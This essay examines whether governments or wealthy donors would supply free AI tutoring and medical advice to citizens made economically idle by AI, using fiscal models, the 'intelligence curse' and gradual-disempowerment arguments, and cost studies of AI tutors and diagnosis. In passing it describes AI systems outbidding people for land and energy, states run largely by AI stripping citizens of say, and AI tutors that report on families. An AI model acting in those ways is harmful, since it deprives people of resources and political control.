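# Whether free AI tutoring and medicine would be provided by default to citizens whose labor is no longer needed

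## The question and the assumptions behind it

Governments pay for schools and clinics partly because educated, healthy people earn more, pay more tax and make better soldiers. If artificial intelligence (AI) and robots came to do nearly all of a country's work, including its army's, those reasons would weaken or vanish, and several researchers expect that governments would then neglect their people. One reply is that the same AI would make teaching and medical advice so cheap that a government would hardly need a reason to supply them. Whether that is right depends on costs, motives and what exactly people would receive.

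In an imagined case, Ruth is forty-one and used to process insurance claims. AI systems now do that job and every other job she could learn, and her government gets its money by taxing the companies that run them. Her seven-year-old son, Daniel, has asthma that wakes him most nights, and he cannot yet read. Ruth has no wage, and whatever the state pays her does not cover a private doctor or a tutor. Daniel needs a person or an AI system to work out what triggers his attacks, give him the right inhaler, check a month later that it helps, and teach him to read. The question is whether he would get this help free, even though the government would lose no revenue if he didn't.

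People in Ruth's position are *idle citizens*, meaning that neither the economy nor the state needs their labor because AI and robots do the work. The term is not a judgment of character, and Ruth may be busy all day. She differs from an ordinary unemployed person, who is looking for a job that somebody might offer.

The argument assumes mass idleness of this kind, which has not yet happened. The US unemployment rate was 4% in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). That rate makes the job market look slightly better than it was, since 178,000 people left the labor force that month. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *The Employment Situation* (2026), had counted 163.6 million people in work in October, and the employed share of the population had barely changed since January. The data on pay are more worrying.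 Workers' share of US output fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, so much of the fall came before today's AI, and it is still far from zero. Even very capable AI would not necessarily reduce it to zero. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, plan tax policy for a world with little human work, but note that people may still want some things made or done by other people.

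### Why states have had a stake in health and schooling

The US federal government gets about three quarters of its tax revenue from labor, according to *The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter article by the same two economists. A government funded this way has a financial stake in how well its people work. In *Exploring the Effects of Medicaid During Childhood on the Economy*, Ash, Carrington and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate the size of that stake for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They wrote the paper for the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget estimates for the US Congress.

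They reason that a child who gains a year of health coverage grows up, on average, a little healthier and better educated, and earns roughly 0.5% more in each year of adult life. For someone who would have earned $50,000 a year, that is an extra $250. If taxes rise and benefits fall by a combined 40 cents for each additional dollar earned, the government gains $100 a year. Better workers also make capital more productive, which adds about $12.50 a year in tax on the owners of that capital. A year of coverage costs about $1,700. The government's gains over the person's career are worth about $3,400 in today's money if discounted at the government's own borrowing rate, or about $800 at a higher rate that allows for market risk.

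These are rough numbers. Studies that followed children from Medicaid's early expansions implied an earnings gain closer to 1.5%, while an estimate based on birth weight, chronic illness and years of schooling gave 0.5%. Ash and colleagues averaged the two, then lowered the result because today's children are less poor and have other ways to get insurance. The main estimates also assume that the money comes out of other spending. If the government borrows it instead, the Congressional Budget Office expects the government to recover only a quarter to a half of the cost.

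For Daniel, the exact percentage makes no difference because the whole return depends on the child's future work, and half a percent of zero earnings is zero. The share that goes to owners of capital would also disappear, since it comes from having better workers. The gains arrive while the child is between twenty and sixty-five, so a finance ministry that expected human labor to lose its value in twenty years would have grounds to write off most of the return today, even while nearly everyone still had work.

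On the lower estimate, however, the government gets back only $800 of the $1,700 it spends covering a child. Congress has nonetheless required every state to give children on Medicaid twelve months of continuous coverage. If that estimate is right, future tax receipts could not have been the whole motive.

Korinek and Lockwood's model can illustrate the loss of the tax motive across a whole economy. Output is Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labor, A is the general level of technology and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Wages are (1−α)·Y, and a tax on wages cannot raise more than the wages themselves. With α at 0.4, wages are 60% of output and a 30% tax on them raises 18% of output. With α at 0.95, the same tax raises 1.5% of output. As α approaches one, the most any wage tax can raise approaches zero as a share of output.

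This need not make the state poor. Korinek and Lockwood would have it tax consumption instead, and later, if AI systems come to absorb much of the economy's output themselves, tax the capital those systems pile up. So Ruth's government may be very rich, and well able to buy an inhaler. What it has lost is a financial reason to buy one. (A consumption tax might seem to restore the reason, since Ruth is still a customer. But she spends what the state gives her, and a tax on that spending only returns the government's own money.)

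Military needs gave states another reason to invest in the young. *Education and Military Rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2014) uses data on European countries over 150 years and on a larger set of countries since the Second World War. It finds that primary schooling expanded more in countries that faced a military rival or had recently fought a foreign war. Some common cause might lead a government both to enter rivalries and to build schools, so the paper also examines rivalries between a country's neighbors and third countries. Schooling expanded more in those cases too.

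France is one of their two historical cases. Much of the French elite credited Prussia's victory at Sedan in 1870 to Prussian schools and universities, and by 1882 Jules Ferry, the minister of education, had abolished fees in public elementary schools and made attendance compulsory from six to thirteen. In Japan, a government that feared the Western navies ordered four years of compulsory schooling in 1872, and enrollment rose from 28% of school-age children in 1873 to 98% in 1910. The journal version, *Education and military rivalry* (2019), more cautiously describes an association between military threats and investment in education. The data cover schools, not health, though an army that drafts its citizens also needs them to be fit. A force of autonomous drones would have little need for educated or fit citizens.

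### The case that states would stop caring

*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Drago and Laine (2025), gave the best-known name to the fear that follows from this. It starts from the premise that states, corporations and large bureaucracies look after ordinary people out of self-interest, not kindness. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten the hold of these powerful actors on power, by voting or by revolt. AI that replaces labor removes the first reason to look after people. It also weakens the second, since a government with very good surveillance and cheap armed drones has less to fear from a crowd. Under the resulting *intelligence curse*, actors who get their income from AI lose the incentive to invest in people.

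The name is a play on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with more varied economies. Political scientists call a government that lives on resource income a rentier state. It doesn't need taxes from educated workers, so it has less reason to educate people. Drago and Laine apply this argument to schools. They say parents may well still want human teachers, but that won't matter if nobody with money has an incentive to fund the school.

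The record of oil states is mixed, as Drago and Laine acknowledge. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states out of fear. Norway did better than either country, but it was already a settled democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil.

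*Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, makes the comparison less carefully. It lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. Oman's mortality figures are hard to reconcile with that claim. A government with oil money can neglect its people, but Oman shows that it doesn't have to.

Drago and Laine accept that incentives don't guarantee an outcome. Cultures and institutions have considerable inertia, and they expect incentives to win only over the long run. They also consider whether AI might bring such abundance that none of this matters much. They grant that abundance could leave people alive and materially comfortable, and that this would be good, but they worry that comfort without power may not last, because neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping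 point. In the original essay, the best that ordinary people can hope for is "benevolent charity", which Drago and Laine plainly regard as very little to rely on. How far people could rely on it depends partly on what the charity costs the giver, and they give no figures for that.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view of the state through a broader argument. It holds that governments serve people's interests as well as they do largely because they need people as taxpayers, clerks, and soldiers and police who might refuse an order. States provide public education partly because they need skilled workers and a motivated army. Once AI fills those roles, elections may continue while officials have less and less reason to act on the results. This can happen without anyone planning it, as each ministry adopts AI because it is cheaper or because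 a rival country has already done so.

Kulveit and colleagues allow that services could improve along the way. In the milder of their two scenarios, a state run largely by AI might look "highly efficient and even benevolent", with less crime and petty corruption, while its citizens lose any real say in how it is run. In the harsher scenario, people struggle to meet basic needs, partly because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

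### What would count as an answer

Both arguments, and the reply to them, are about what happens when nobody intervenes. *Provision by default* means that services reach people without a political struggle, a special law or any strong motive on the provider's part. If Daniel gets a tutor only because Ruth marched on parliament, the tutor was not provided by default.

Two kinds of cost affect how likely this is. The *marginal cost* of a service is the cost of serving one more person once the system exists. For a reading lesson from an AI tutor, that is mostly a little computing time and electricity. The *opportunity cost* of a resource is the value of the best other use for it. The chip that runs Daniel's lesson could be doing paid work for somebody else, and the land under his school could hold a data center. A lesson with a low marginal cost can therefore still be expensive to a government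 that has more profitable uses for its chips. Kulveit and colleagues have opportunity cost in mind when they imagine people being outbid for land and energy.

People who debate this often treat three questions as one: whether citizens whose labor is no longer needed would get any free AI tutoring or medicine, how good those services would be, and whose purposes they would serve.

Drago and Laine mostly address whether Ruth gets anything at all, and falling costs bear most obviously on that question. But Ruth can get something and still benefit very little. Suppose the state gives every household a login to an AI doctor and an AI tutor. The doctor correctly tells Ruth that Daniel needs a steroid inhaler, but no pharmacy will give her one. Daniel opens the tutor twice, gets bored and goes back to his games. This is *nominal provision*, which gives people access to a service. *Effective provision*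 makes them healthier or better taught, so Daniel would sleep through the night and be able to read by the end of the year. A government that mainly wants to look generous could settle for nominal provision.

A good service may still serve its provider's purposes. Ferry's schools were effective by ordinary measures. French literacy rose from 80% in 1870 to 96% in 1912, and the 1870 figure was probably too high, since many people counted as literate could not understand what they read. Aghion and colleagues recount that the same schools taught children from the first day that their first duty was to defend the fatherland, and the state got its soldiers in 1914. An AI tutor could teach Daniel to read very well and also teach him whom to obey, and a device that listens to his breathing at night could also listen to his mother.

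The low cost of these services doesn't protect against that. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when citizens come to depend on state support, they lose economic leverage over the state, which gains leverage over them. Free tutoring and medicine would be part of that support, so Ruth would have a lot to lose by offending whoever provides them.

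## The argument that cheap services need only weak motives

Drago and Laine think charity is very little to rely on. People who are less worried reply with the *cheapness argument*, which is that when a service costs almost nothing, any positive motive, however weak, is enough for someone to provide it. For example, a government that would never spend a tenth of its income on families like Ruth's might still spend a thousandth, and that will pay for both a tutor and a doctor if AI makes them cheap enough.

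Online debates about AI and power often include a compressed version. AI will create enormous wealth, some of the people who end up with it will be at least slightly altruistic, and they would rather part with a millionth of what they own than watch a catastrophe they could have prevented. For teaching and medicine in particular, the argument needs five premises:

1. AI will reduce the cost of good teaching and medical care to a tiny share of what governments or very rich people have to spend.
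2. At least one of these possible providers will have some motive to serve idle citizens.
3. Apart from the cost, that provider will have no reason against it that is stronger than the motive.
4. Nobody else will stop the provider.
5. A provider with more reason to offer a service than to withhold it will actually offer it.

If all five are true, idle citizens will get good teaching and care by default.

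Several motives would satisfy the second premise. A provider may care about Ruth and Daniel for their own sake (a *humanitarian motive*), may want people to accept or admire it as a rightful ruler (a *legitimacy motive*), or may want to shape, watch or discipline them through the service (a *control motive*). Much of the argument's appeal is that it is hard to imagine a government with none of these motives. The fifth premise could fail because governments leave many cheap and popular things undone when no official has the job of doing them. AI might help here too, since a ruler could assign the whole task to a capable and obedient AI in one sentence.

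### A small share of a very large fortune

The best-known versions of this argument are about wealth in general. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander responded to an essay by Rudolf Laine, which predicted that whoever owns capital when AI takes over all work will stay on top permanently. Alexander allowed that the world might by then be so rich that a tiny amount of redistribution, plus private charity, would let even the poor "live like kings". He qualified this with a "maybe" and linked to what he called a strong objection. He also gave reasons to doubt that the inequality would last, including one he found "pretty likely", that governments would stay in control and voters would tax the plutocrats. That may well be right, but it depends on voters who want a large share and have the power to take it, so it doesn't support the idea that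 weak motives are enough.

A year later Alexander was more confident. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) makes fun of well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear they will join a "permanent underclass" unless they get rich before AI takes their jobs. Alexander thinks a few oligarchs are unlikely to capture everything. Even if they do, he says, his readers will be fine and will at worst each own a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate.

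Alexander later decided he had got the tone wrong, and in *Open Thread 415* (2026) he set out the calculation behind the joke. If the economy grows by a factor of G, 1/G of the new total is enough to support everyone at today's standard of living. Growth of 100 times, which he compares to the Industrial Revolution, would lower the necessary share to 1%. Growth of a million times, which he associates with colonizing the solar system, would lower it to 0.0001%. By his figures, the United States now redistributes about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so he expects redistribution to reach the necessary share.

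The 25% is poor evidence about how a government would treat idle citizens, because it comes from a state that depends on its people's work and votes. The 2% comes closer to measuring what people give voluntarily, although it includes gifts to churches, universities and museums. Still, 2% is twice what the hundredfold case requires, so half of the giving could go elsewhere and the rest would be enough, provided that food, land and energy didn't become more expensive as the economy grew.

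Alexander also concedes that people in the first industries AI takes over may have "a very bad time" before growth reaches that scale. He calls their suffering temporary, which is fair for an adult with savings, but Daniel is seven, and a ten-year gap would take up the rest of his childhood.

The pledge that Alexander mentioned has since become much larger. Fortune (2026) reported that all seven of Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and Forbes estimates that each founder has about $3.7 billion. The pledges would total roughly $21 billion, or more if investors accept the higher valuation that the company was reportedly discussing. An endowment of that size earning 5% a year would pay each year for a $200 service for about five million people, or a $20,000 service for about fifty thousand. Amodei still worries about inequality despite such gifts, and in the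 letter that Fortune quotes, he warns of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

Laine had made a similar calculation for the whole world. He assumed that American billionaires would give 1% of their wealth to people abroad, and found that their wealth would have to double sixteen times, growing more than 65,000-fold, before that 1% could provide every person on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. (Eight billion gifts of that size come to $4,000 trillion, while his answer implies that the billionaires owned roughly $6 trillion, 1% of which is $60 billion.) This would take eight years if their wealth doubled every six months, but more than two centuries if it grew at an ordinary 5% a year. Laine was not much reassured, since people without capital might still never again be able to change anything, and slower growth could put even their material comfort at risk.

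An AI tutor and an AI doctor are a much smaller gift than half a million dollars. Suppose, for illustration, that together they cost $200 per person per year. Serving all eight billion people would then cost $1.6 trillion a year, and billionaires who gave away 1% of their wealth annually could afford it after five doublings instead of sixteen. Serving a single country of 50 million people would cost $10 billion a year, which they could pay today. The argument is easier to defend for cheap services than for wealth in general because it requires much less growth.

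### Services that become nearly free

Alexander's and Laine's calculations, however, are about money. Alexander mentions hospitals only when complaining about OpenAI's announced plan to restructure itself, which included a nonprofit arm that would fund projects in health care, education and science. On his pessimistic reading, investors would keep the gains from AI and buy off everyone else by "funding some hospitals or something". He evidently thought this was a poor substitute for a share of the wealth.

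Giving people money instead of services changes who controls quality. People with enough money can choose a doctor and leave a bad one. If they get a free AI doctor instead, whoever provides it decides how good it is, and they may have no other doctor to turn to.

Vinod Khosla, a technology investor and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, predicts near-free AI tutors for every child and near-free medical expertise for everyone in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (Khosla Ventures). He estimates that within 25 years AI could do 80% of the work in 80% of all jobs, including doctors' jobs. Education, along with legal and financial advice, would become a "near-free" government service, as basic as roads and defense. People in an Indian village might get better primary care than patients at Stanford, because the village would have fewer established doctors and institutions to resist the change.

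Khosla thinks the poorer half of the world has the most to gain. According to research he cites from *The Lancet*, published about twenty years earlier, better primary care could prevent 63% of child deaths in the 42 countries where most such deaths occurred, saving about six million lives a year. He thinks AI could make this care nearly free. But a child with pneumonia needs antibiotics as well as a diagnosis. Khosla answers that AI and robots will also make drugs, materials and most labor much cheaper, which is a far bolder prediction than that advice will become cheap.

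Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made a more modest prediction in a 2025 television interview, reported by NBC DFW, saying that within a decade AI would make "great medical advice, great tutoring" free and commonplace. His prediction covers medical advice but not medicines such as Daniel's inhaler.

These predictions approach cheapness from the other side. What matters to a giver is the share

share of wealth needed = (cost per person × number of people) / giver's wealth.

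Alexander and Laine expect the economy to become enormous, while Khosla and Gates expect the cost of the services per person to fall. Khosla's argument doesn't need explosive growth. He imagines rich economies growing at 5% a year instead of 2%, and at 5% an economy takes about 94 years to become a hundred times larger. If explosive growth and falling costs happened together, the share of the economy needed to pay for the services would shrink much faster than either side assumes.

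Khosla argues that services will be cheap, but he relies on voters rather than weak motives to spread the benefits. He thinks a small elite could thrive while everyone else struggles, especially "in a democracy that drifts without strong policy". He expects voters to prevent this through redistribution and minimum living standards, because capitalism in the West operates with their permission. Alexander argues that weak motives are enough, but he applies this to wealth. None of these four writers defends the whole argument for teaching and medicine.

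### The argument as an inequality

A single inequality can summarize the considerations on both sides, although none of these writers uses it. A provider offers a service of quality q if

wB(q) + L(q) + K(q) > C(q) + R(q).

Each term is an amount in dollars per person per year. B is what the service is worth to the person who receives it, and w is the weight that the provider gives to that person's welfare. A provider with w = 1 cares about a dollar's worth of benefit to Ruth as much as about a dollar of its own, and one with w = 0 doesn't care about her at all. L is the value to the provider of the legitimacy it gains, and K the value of the control it gains. C is the cost. R is the risk that healthier and better-educated people pose to the provider, for example because they are better at organizing against it. (L and K have nothing to do with the labor and capital in Korinek and Lockwood's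 formula.)

*Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (2025) applies a similar model to ordinary governments. An elite decides whether to spend tax revenue on public goods or keep it, and a weight α measures how much it values the public goods. If α is below a certain threshold, the elite always keeps the money. Above that threshold, its choice can still depend on the citizens. Some of them ask what would happen if everybody behaved as they do, and they contribute more when the money goes to something useful. If enough citizens reason this way, the tax base grows so much that providing public goods becomes the elite's best choice. Idle citizens like Ruth have little or no income of their own to tax, so their willingness to contribute could not change the government's decision in this way, and the decision would depend much more on the government's own motives.

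If a provider is moved only by kindness and sees no risk, L, K and R are zero and the condition becomes w > C/B. Suppose good teaching and care are worth $5,000 a year to someone in Daniel's position. If they cost $20,000 a year, w must be above 4, which means the provider must care about him more than four times as much as about itself. If they cost $200, w must be above only 0.04, and if they cost $2, above 0.0004. The necessary weight approaches zero as C does, so the cheapness argument is correct under these conditions.

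But when the cost C falls to zero, the decision depends on the other terms. Suppose a government gives Daniel's interests a weight of 0.001, so that his $5,000 benefit is worth $5 to it. If it also expects an educated Daniel to be a nuisance, and would pay $6 a year to avoid that, it will withhold a tutor that costs it nothing. A low price lets weak reasons decide the matter, whether they favor providing the service or oppose it. A $6 worry might sway a nearly indifferent government, but not one with strong motives to educate people.

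If the inequality is true for some q, the provider will offer something, but not necessarily the version that helps people most. It will choose the version for which the left side exceeds the right by the largest amount. Suppose Ruth's government can offer either of two services. A bare login to an AI doctor and tutor costs $1 per person and is worth $100 to her family. A service that also follows up, notices when Daniel stops reading and gets him the right inhaler costs $200 and is worth $5,000. With w = 0.03 and no other motives, the government values the login at $3 and the better service at $150. It would gain $2 from the login and lose $50 on the better service, so it offers the login.

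If the cost of the good service then falls to $20, its surplus is $130 and the government switches to it. So if a provider cares about its people even a little, falling costs make the service better as well as more likely to be provided.

A provider that only wants to look generous will keep choosing the login as long as it is even slightly cheaper, if outsiders can't tell the two services apart and both therefore earn it the same $5 worth of admiration. Suppose a government could also have a tutor that teaches just as well and reports what Daniel's parents say at home. If it values those reports at $10 a year, it will prefer that tutor even when every version is free.

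The discussion so far treats a weak motive as a low weight on other people's welfare. Alexander and Laine instead describe it as a small share of income a provider is willing to give away, which leads to a simpler test. For example, a state might have $10 trillion in revenue, 50 million citizens, all of them idle, and a ruler willing to spend 1% of revenue on teaching and medicine.

| Cost per citizen per year | Total cost | Share of revenue | Within the 1%? |
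|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $10 billion | 0.1% | Yes |
| $2,000 | $100 billion | 1% | Just |
| $20,000 | $1 trillion | 10% | No |

The same ruler, with the same concern for citizens, provides the $200 service and refuses the $20,000 one. If good care cost $20,000, the ruler could provide it to one citizen in ten or give everyone care that costs a tenth as much, and could publicly describe either as free medicine.

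The ruler may also have to pay for more than teaching and medicine. Food and rent for 50 million people at $10,000 each would take 5% of revenue. A ruler who spends only 1% could therefore give Daniel an excellent tutor and still leave him hungry, because AI lowers the cost of software more than the cost of food.

If revenue rises tenfold, a ruler who always gives citizens 1% of it gives ten times as much, and the $20,000 service becomes affordable. But a ruler who places a low weight on citizens' welfare gives more only if an extra dollar now matters less to the ruler. That is plausible for a billionaire who can already buy everything they want, but less so for a state in an arms race, which can always find a use for another trillion dollars.

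### A kind ruler or one kind billionaire

The premises don't specify who provides the services. In one version of the argument, a single ruler or government controls nearly everything, and that ruler has to be at least slightly kind. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* defends a similar view about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that secure power tends to purify a ruler's motives over time, and that this usually outweighs both the corrupting effect of competing for power and the tendency of that competition to select the wrong people. It concludes that the greatest possible concentration of power may be the safest route, because rivals with powerful AI would endanger one another and everyone else. Critics reply that unkind people are more likely to gain power and that kind rulers become less kind over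 time.

Security lowers two terms in the inequality. A ruler whom nobody can overthrow has little to fear from educated citizens, so R falls, and little need of their approval, so L falls too. If control is no longer worth much either, only wB is left, and the outcome depends on whether one person's w is above zero.

Alexander's joke about Amodei's galaxies belongs to a different version of the argument, in which many people are rich and only one of them has to be kind. If each very rich person has a 5% chance of being generous enough, the chance that at least one in a hundred such people will be is more than 99%, compared with 5% for a lone ruler. This assumes that their characters are independent, which is doubtful if they all got rich in the same way. With software, that one person could also reach a whole country, since pupils don't have to live near the donor to use an AI tutor.

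This version has two weaknesses of its own. One is that somebody may stop the donor. When a billionaire pays for Daniel's tutor, his government pays nothing, so it has no budget reason to refuse. It may still refuse because of R, or because it wants to be the only one who teaches him. The risk also grows with the number of powerful people who might interfere. If each of a hundred has an independent 1% chance of being both willing and able to block the service, the chance that nobody does is 37%. Secure property rights and a free internet would reduce that danger, but both depend on the government.

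The argument's other weakness is that it depends on the cost per person. Elon Musk's wealth was nearly $700 billion in January 2026, according to Fortune. A service costing $200 per person per year for 50 million people would use about 1.4% of that annually, so one donor that rich could fund it more or less indefinitely. At $20,000 per person, the money would run out in a little over eight months.

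## What AI tutoring and medical advice cost, and who could supply them

The earlier costs of $200 and $20,000 per person were illustrations. Researchers have measured the cost of the knowledge part of each service, such as explaining fractions, asking about a cough, or working out what is wrong and what to do about it. Their figures leave out the drugs, buildings and machines that Daniel would also need.

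### The cost of an hour's teaching

The best figures for teaching come from *StudentBench* (2026), which compared AI tutors with expert human tutors for the GRE, an exam that many American graduate schools use to select students. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues ran the experiment in the summer of 2026. Handshake, which runs a job platform for students, funded the work and recruited the participants from its users.

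The 2,383 participants first took a test of 27 questions in mathematics or verbal reasoning (a few did both subjects) and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. For the next hour, they were randomly assigned to a lesson from an AI tutor, a lesson from a person, or educational videos unrelated to the GRE. Then they took a second test with new questions on the same topics. The 13 AI tutors in each subject were general-purpose models with fairly short instructions. They planned a lesson around the student's mistakes, wrote practice problems and taught by typed chat. The human tutors saw the same mistakes and taught by video call. All had either written GRE questions for a living or tutored for the exam for at least five years.

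Students with an AI tutor improved 6.15 percentage points more than students who watched videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers. Students with a human tutor also did better than the video group.

Northcutt and colleagues compared the two kinds of tutor using an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole plausible range for the true difference lies within a margin that researchers consider too small to matter. Failing to find a difference in an ordinary significance test is weak evidence that two things are equal, because a small study can miss a real difference. The margin here was 4.09 percentage points in either direction, or about one question in 27. On average, students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors. The 90% confidence interval ran from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more, which is within the margin, so AI tutors met the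 test for equivalence.

It also passed for mathematics alone, but not for verbal reasoning alone, where the human tutors had a higher average than any AI tutor. The data on human tutors are rather limited, with 140 sessions and nine tutors in each subject, compared with more than 2,100 sessions with AI.

Running the AI tutors cost between $0.067 and $21.24 per session, including the lesson plan and the practice problems. The cheapest was Google's Gemma 4 31B, an *open-weight model*, which means that anyone can download its files and run it on their own hardware. The most expensive was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. For human tutors, Northcutt and colleagues used a rate of $75 an hour, which a test-preparation company had published in 2018. If Daniel had a tutor to himself for a school year of 950 hours, the cost at those rates would be:

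| Tutor | Cost per hour | Cost of 950 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.067 | $64 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | about $1 | about $1,000 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | $21.24 | about $20,000 |
| A human tutor | $75 | about $71,000 |

Hardly any children have a private tutor all year, so the last row overstates what a government would save. A teacher who cost the same $75 an hour but taught 25 pupils at once would cost $3 per pupil per hour, or $2,850 a year. Gemma costs about 2% as much as this shared teacher, but GPT-5.5 Pro costs seven times as much, so an AI tutor is not necessarily cheaper than a school.

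The most expensive model, GPT-5.5 Pro, did not teach better than much cheaper ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced a similar gain at a twentieth of the price, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on average, cost less and answered faster. Speed may partly explain this, since GPT-5.5 Pro typically took 31 seconds to reply and the fastest model took about two. In mathematics, students who got quicker replies wrote more messages, students who wrote more got more practice problems right, and students who got more right improved more. This pattern did not appear in verbal reasoning, and these are correlations, so slow replies may not have reduced learning.

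The paper's headline result is that Gemma matched human tutors at 918 times lower cost per percentage point of improvement. I put less weight on this than on the result for AI tutors as a group.

The researchers tested each tutor separately and did not correct for the number of tests, though each extra test raises the chance that some tutor passes by luck. Six tutors passed, Gemma only narrowly (p = 0.044, against a limit of 0.05). If Gemma's result were a fluke, a provider would have to pay more, but not much more, because every AI tutor that no rival beat on both price and learning was under $5 a session, or under $4,750 for Daniel's school year.

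The figure of 918 also includes improvement that tutoring did not cause, because Northcutt and colleagues divided the cost of a session by the whole rise in score between the two tests. By their numbers, that rise was about 13 points for Gemma's students. AI tutoring added only about six points on average, so roughly half of the rise would probably have happened anyway, from reviewing mistakes and taking a similar test twice.

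Extrapolating from one hour to a school year gives only an estimate of price. The experiment can't show whether the nine-hundredth hour teaches as much as the first, because it measured learning immediately after a single lesson for a single exam. Half the participants were 21 or younger, all could read and write English, and they received $50 for completing a session. No group worked through practice problems alone, so some of the benefit may have come from practice rather than the tutor.

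Northcutt and colleagues also dropped 267 records because people made too little effort on the tests, and another 186 because students with an AI tutor hardly used it, for example by sending fewer than three messages. These rules are reasonable for measuring how well a tutor can teach someone who is trying, but Daniel is seven and might not try. He also can't read, and every AI tutor in the experiment taught by typed chat. He would need one that works by voice, which could cost more than $64 a year.

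### A medical opinion for a few cents

The most impressive recent results in medical AI are in diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to wasteful tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work.

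*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains the method, which turns each of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a kind of interview. The AI or the doctor starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions or orders tests. A second AI model holds the full record and releases a finding only when asked for it. If the record has no result for a test, this model makes up a plausible one, because a missing result would reveal that the test was irrelevant. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

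In the 2026 results, MAI-DxO got 83% of the difficult cases right, while general practitioners and hospital generalists with reference materials got 36%. On a second set of 325 cases, from patients who entered hospital through an emergency department, the scores were 80% and 47%.

The gap between AI and doctors would probably be smaller in a real hospital. Patients with diseases as obscure as those in the journal usually see specialists, often several, but the study included none. Its cases also included no healthy people, according to Nori and colleagues, so it could not show how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people. The emergency cases are more ordinary, but Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians who reviewed 71 of the records corrected the official diagnosis in 13. If the other records have a similar error rate, neither 80% nor 47% is very precise.

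Still, the system clearly contains a great deal of medical knowledge, most of it from the ordinary language model inside it. GPT-5 with a short, basic prompt got 78.9% of the difficult cases right, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report. The panel of imaginary doctors added about four percentage points. So a provider could offer advice of nearly this quality by using an existing general-purpose model instead of Microsoft's system.

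GPT-5 alone ordered scans, laboratory tests and visits that cost an estimated $8,400 per case. Running the AI costs far less. Nori and colleagues put that cost at about 15 cents per case for the 2025 version built on OpenAI's o3 model, and saw little point in reducing it because the tests cost so much more. The newest models may cost more to run, but even at ten times the price, the AI's share of the cost of a difficult diagnosis would be $1.50.

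Simpler questions cost much less. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda, who get brief training and often have no doctor nearby. Five AI models and local doctors and nurses answered them, and experts graded a sample. An AI answer in English cost $0.0035 on average. A doctor's answer cost $5.43 and a nurse's $3.80, though Rutunda and colleagues think they probably paid the clinicians above the usual rate. All five models got better grades than the clinicians, partly because the clinicians' short answers left out important information.

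A chain of clinics in Kenya added an AI adviser to its record system. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the AI's advice on 1,469 real visits. Running the model for all of them cost $7.81, about half a cent per visit.

If Daniel had fifty AI consultations a year at the higher price of 15 cents each, they would cost $7.50. Adding Gemma's lessons brings the total to about $72 a year, well under the $200 used in the earlier examples. So the first premise of the cheapness argument looks sound at today's prices, but only for advice and instruction.

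The cost of checking the AI's advice is a large qualification. The physicians who reviewed the Kenyan visits judged that 7.8% of the AI's responses contained potentially harmful advice. A careful provider would want somebody to look for such mistakes, and human experts are expensive. Rutunda and colleagues paid their graders $9.17 per assessment. They calculated that if Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers each asked one question every working day, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of that rate. The answers themselves would cost about $66,000, at $0.0044 each in Kinyarwanda and 250 working days a year, so checking would cost around 200 times as much as the advice.

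A provider could check a small sample, or have another AI do the checking, as Rutunda and colleagues recommend that researchers learn to do. It could also skip the checking to save money. This would be an obvious saving for a provider that cares very little about Ruth, since she is unlikely to notice.

### Whether prices will keep falling

Northcutt and colleagues expect AI tutoring to get cheaper as models improve and cost less to run. They mention that in 2026 Google halved the price of Gemini 3.6 Flash per token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. However, the lower price is a promotion that ends on December 31, 2026, so it is better evidence of competition between AI companies this year than of a lasting trend.

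Cheap models have also been improving. Between May and September 2026, the scores of successive Google Flash models rose from 76% to 89% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of tasks on a computer's command line. If a cheap model this year can do what only an expensive one could do last year, the price of a given level of ability falls even when the price per token stays the same.

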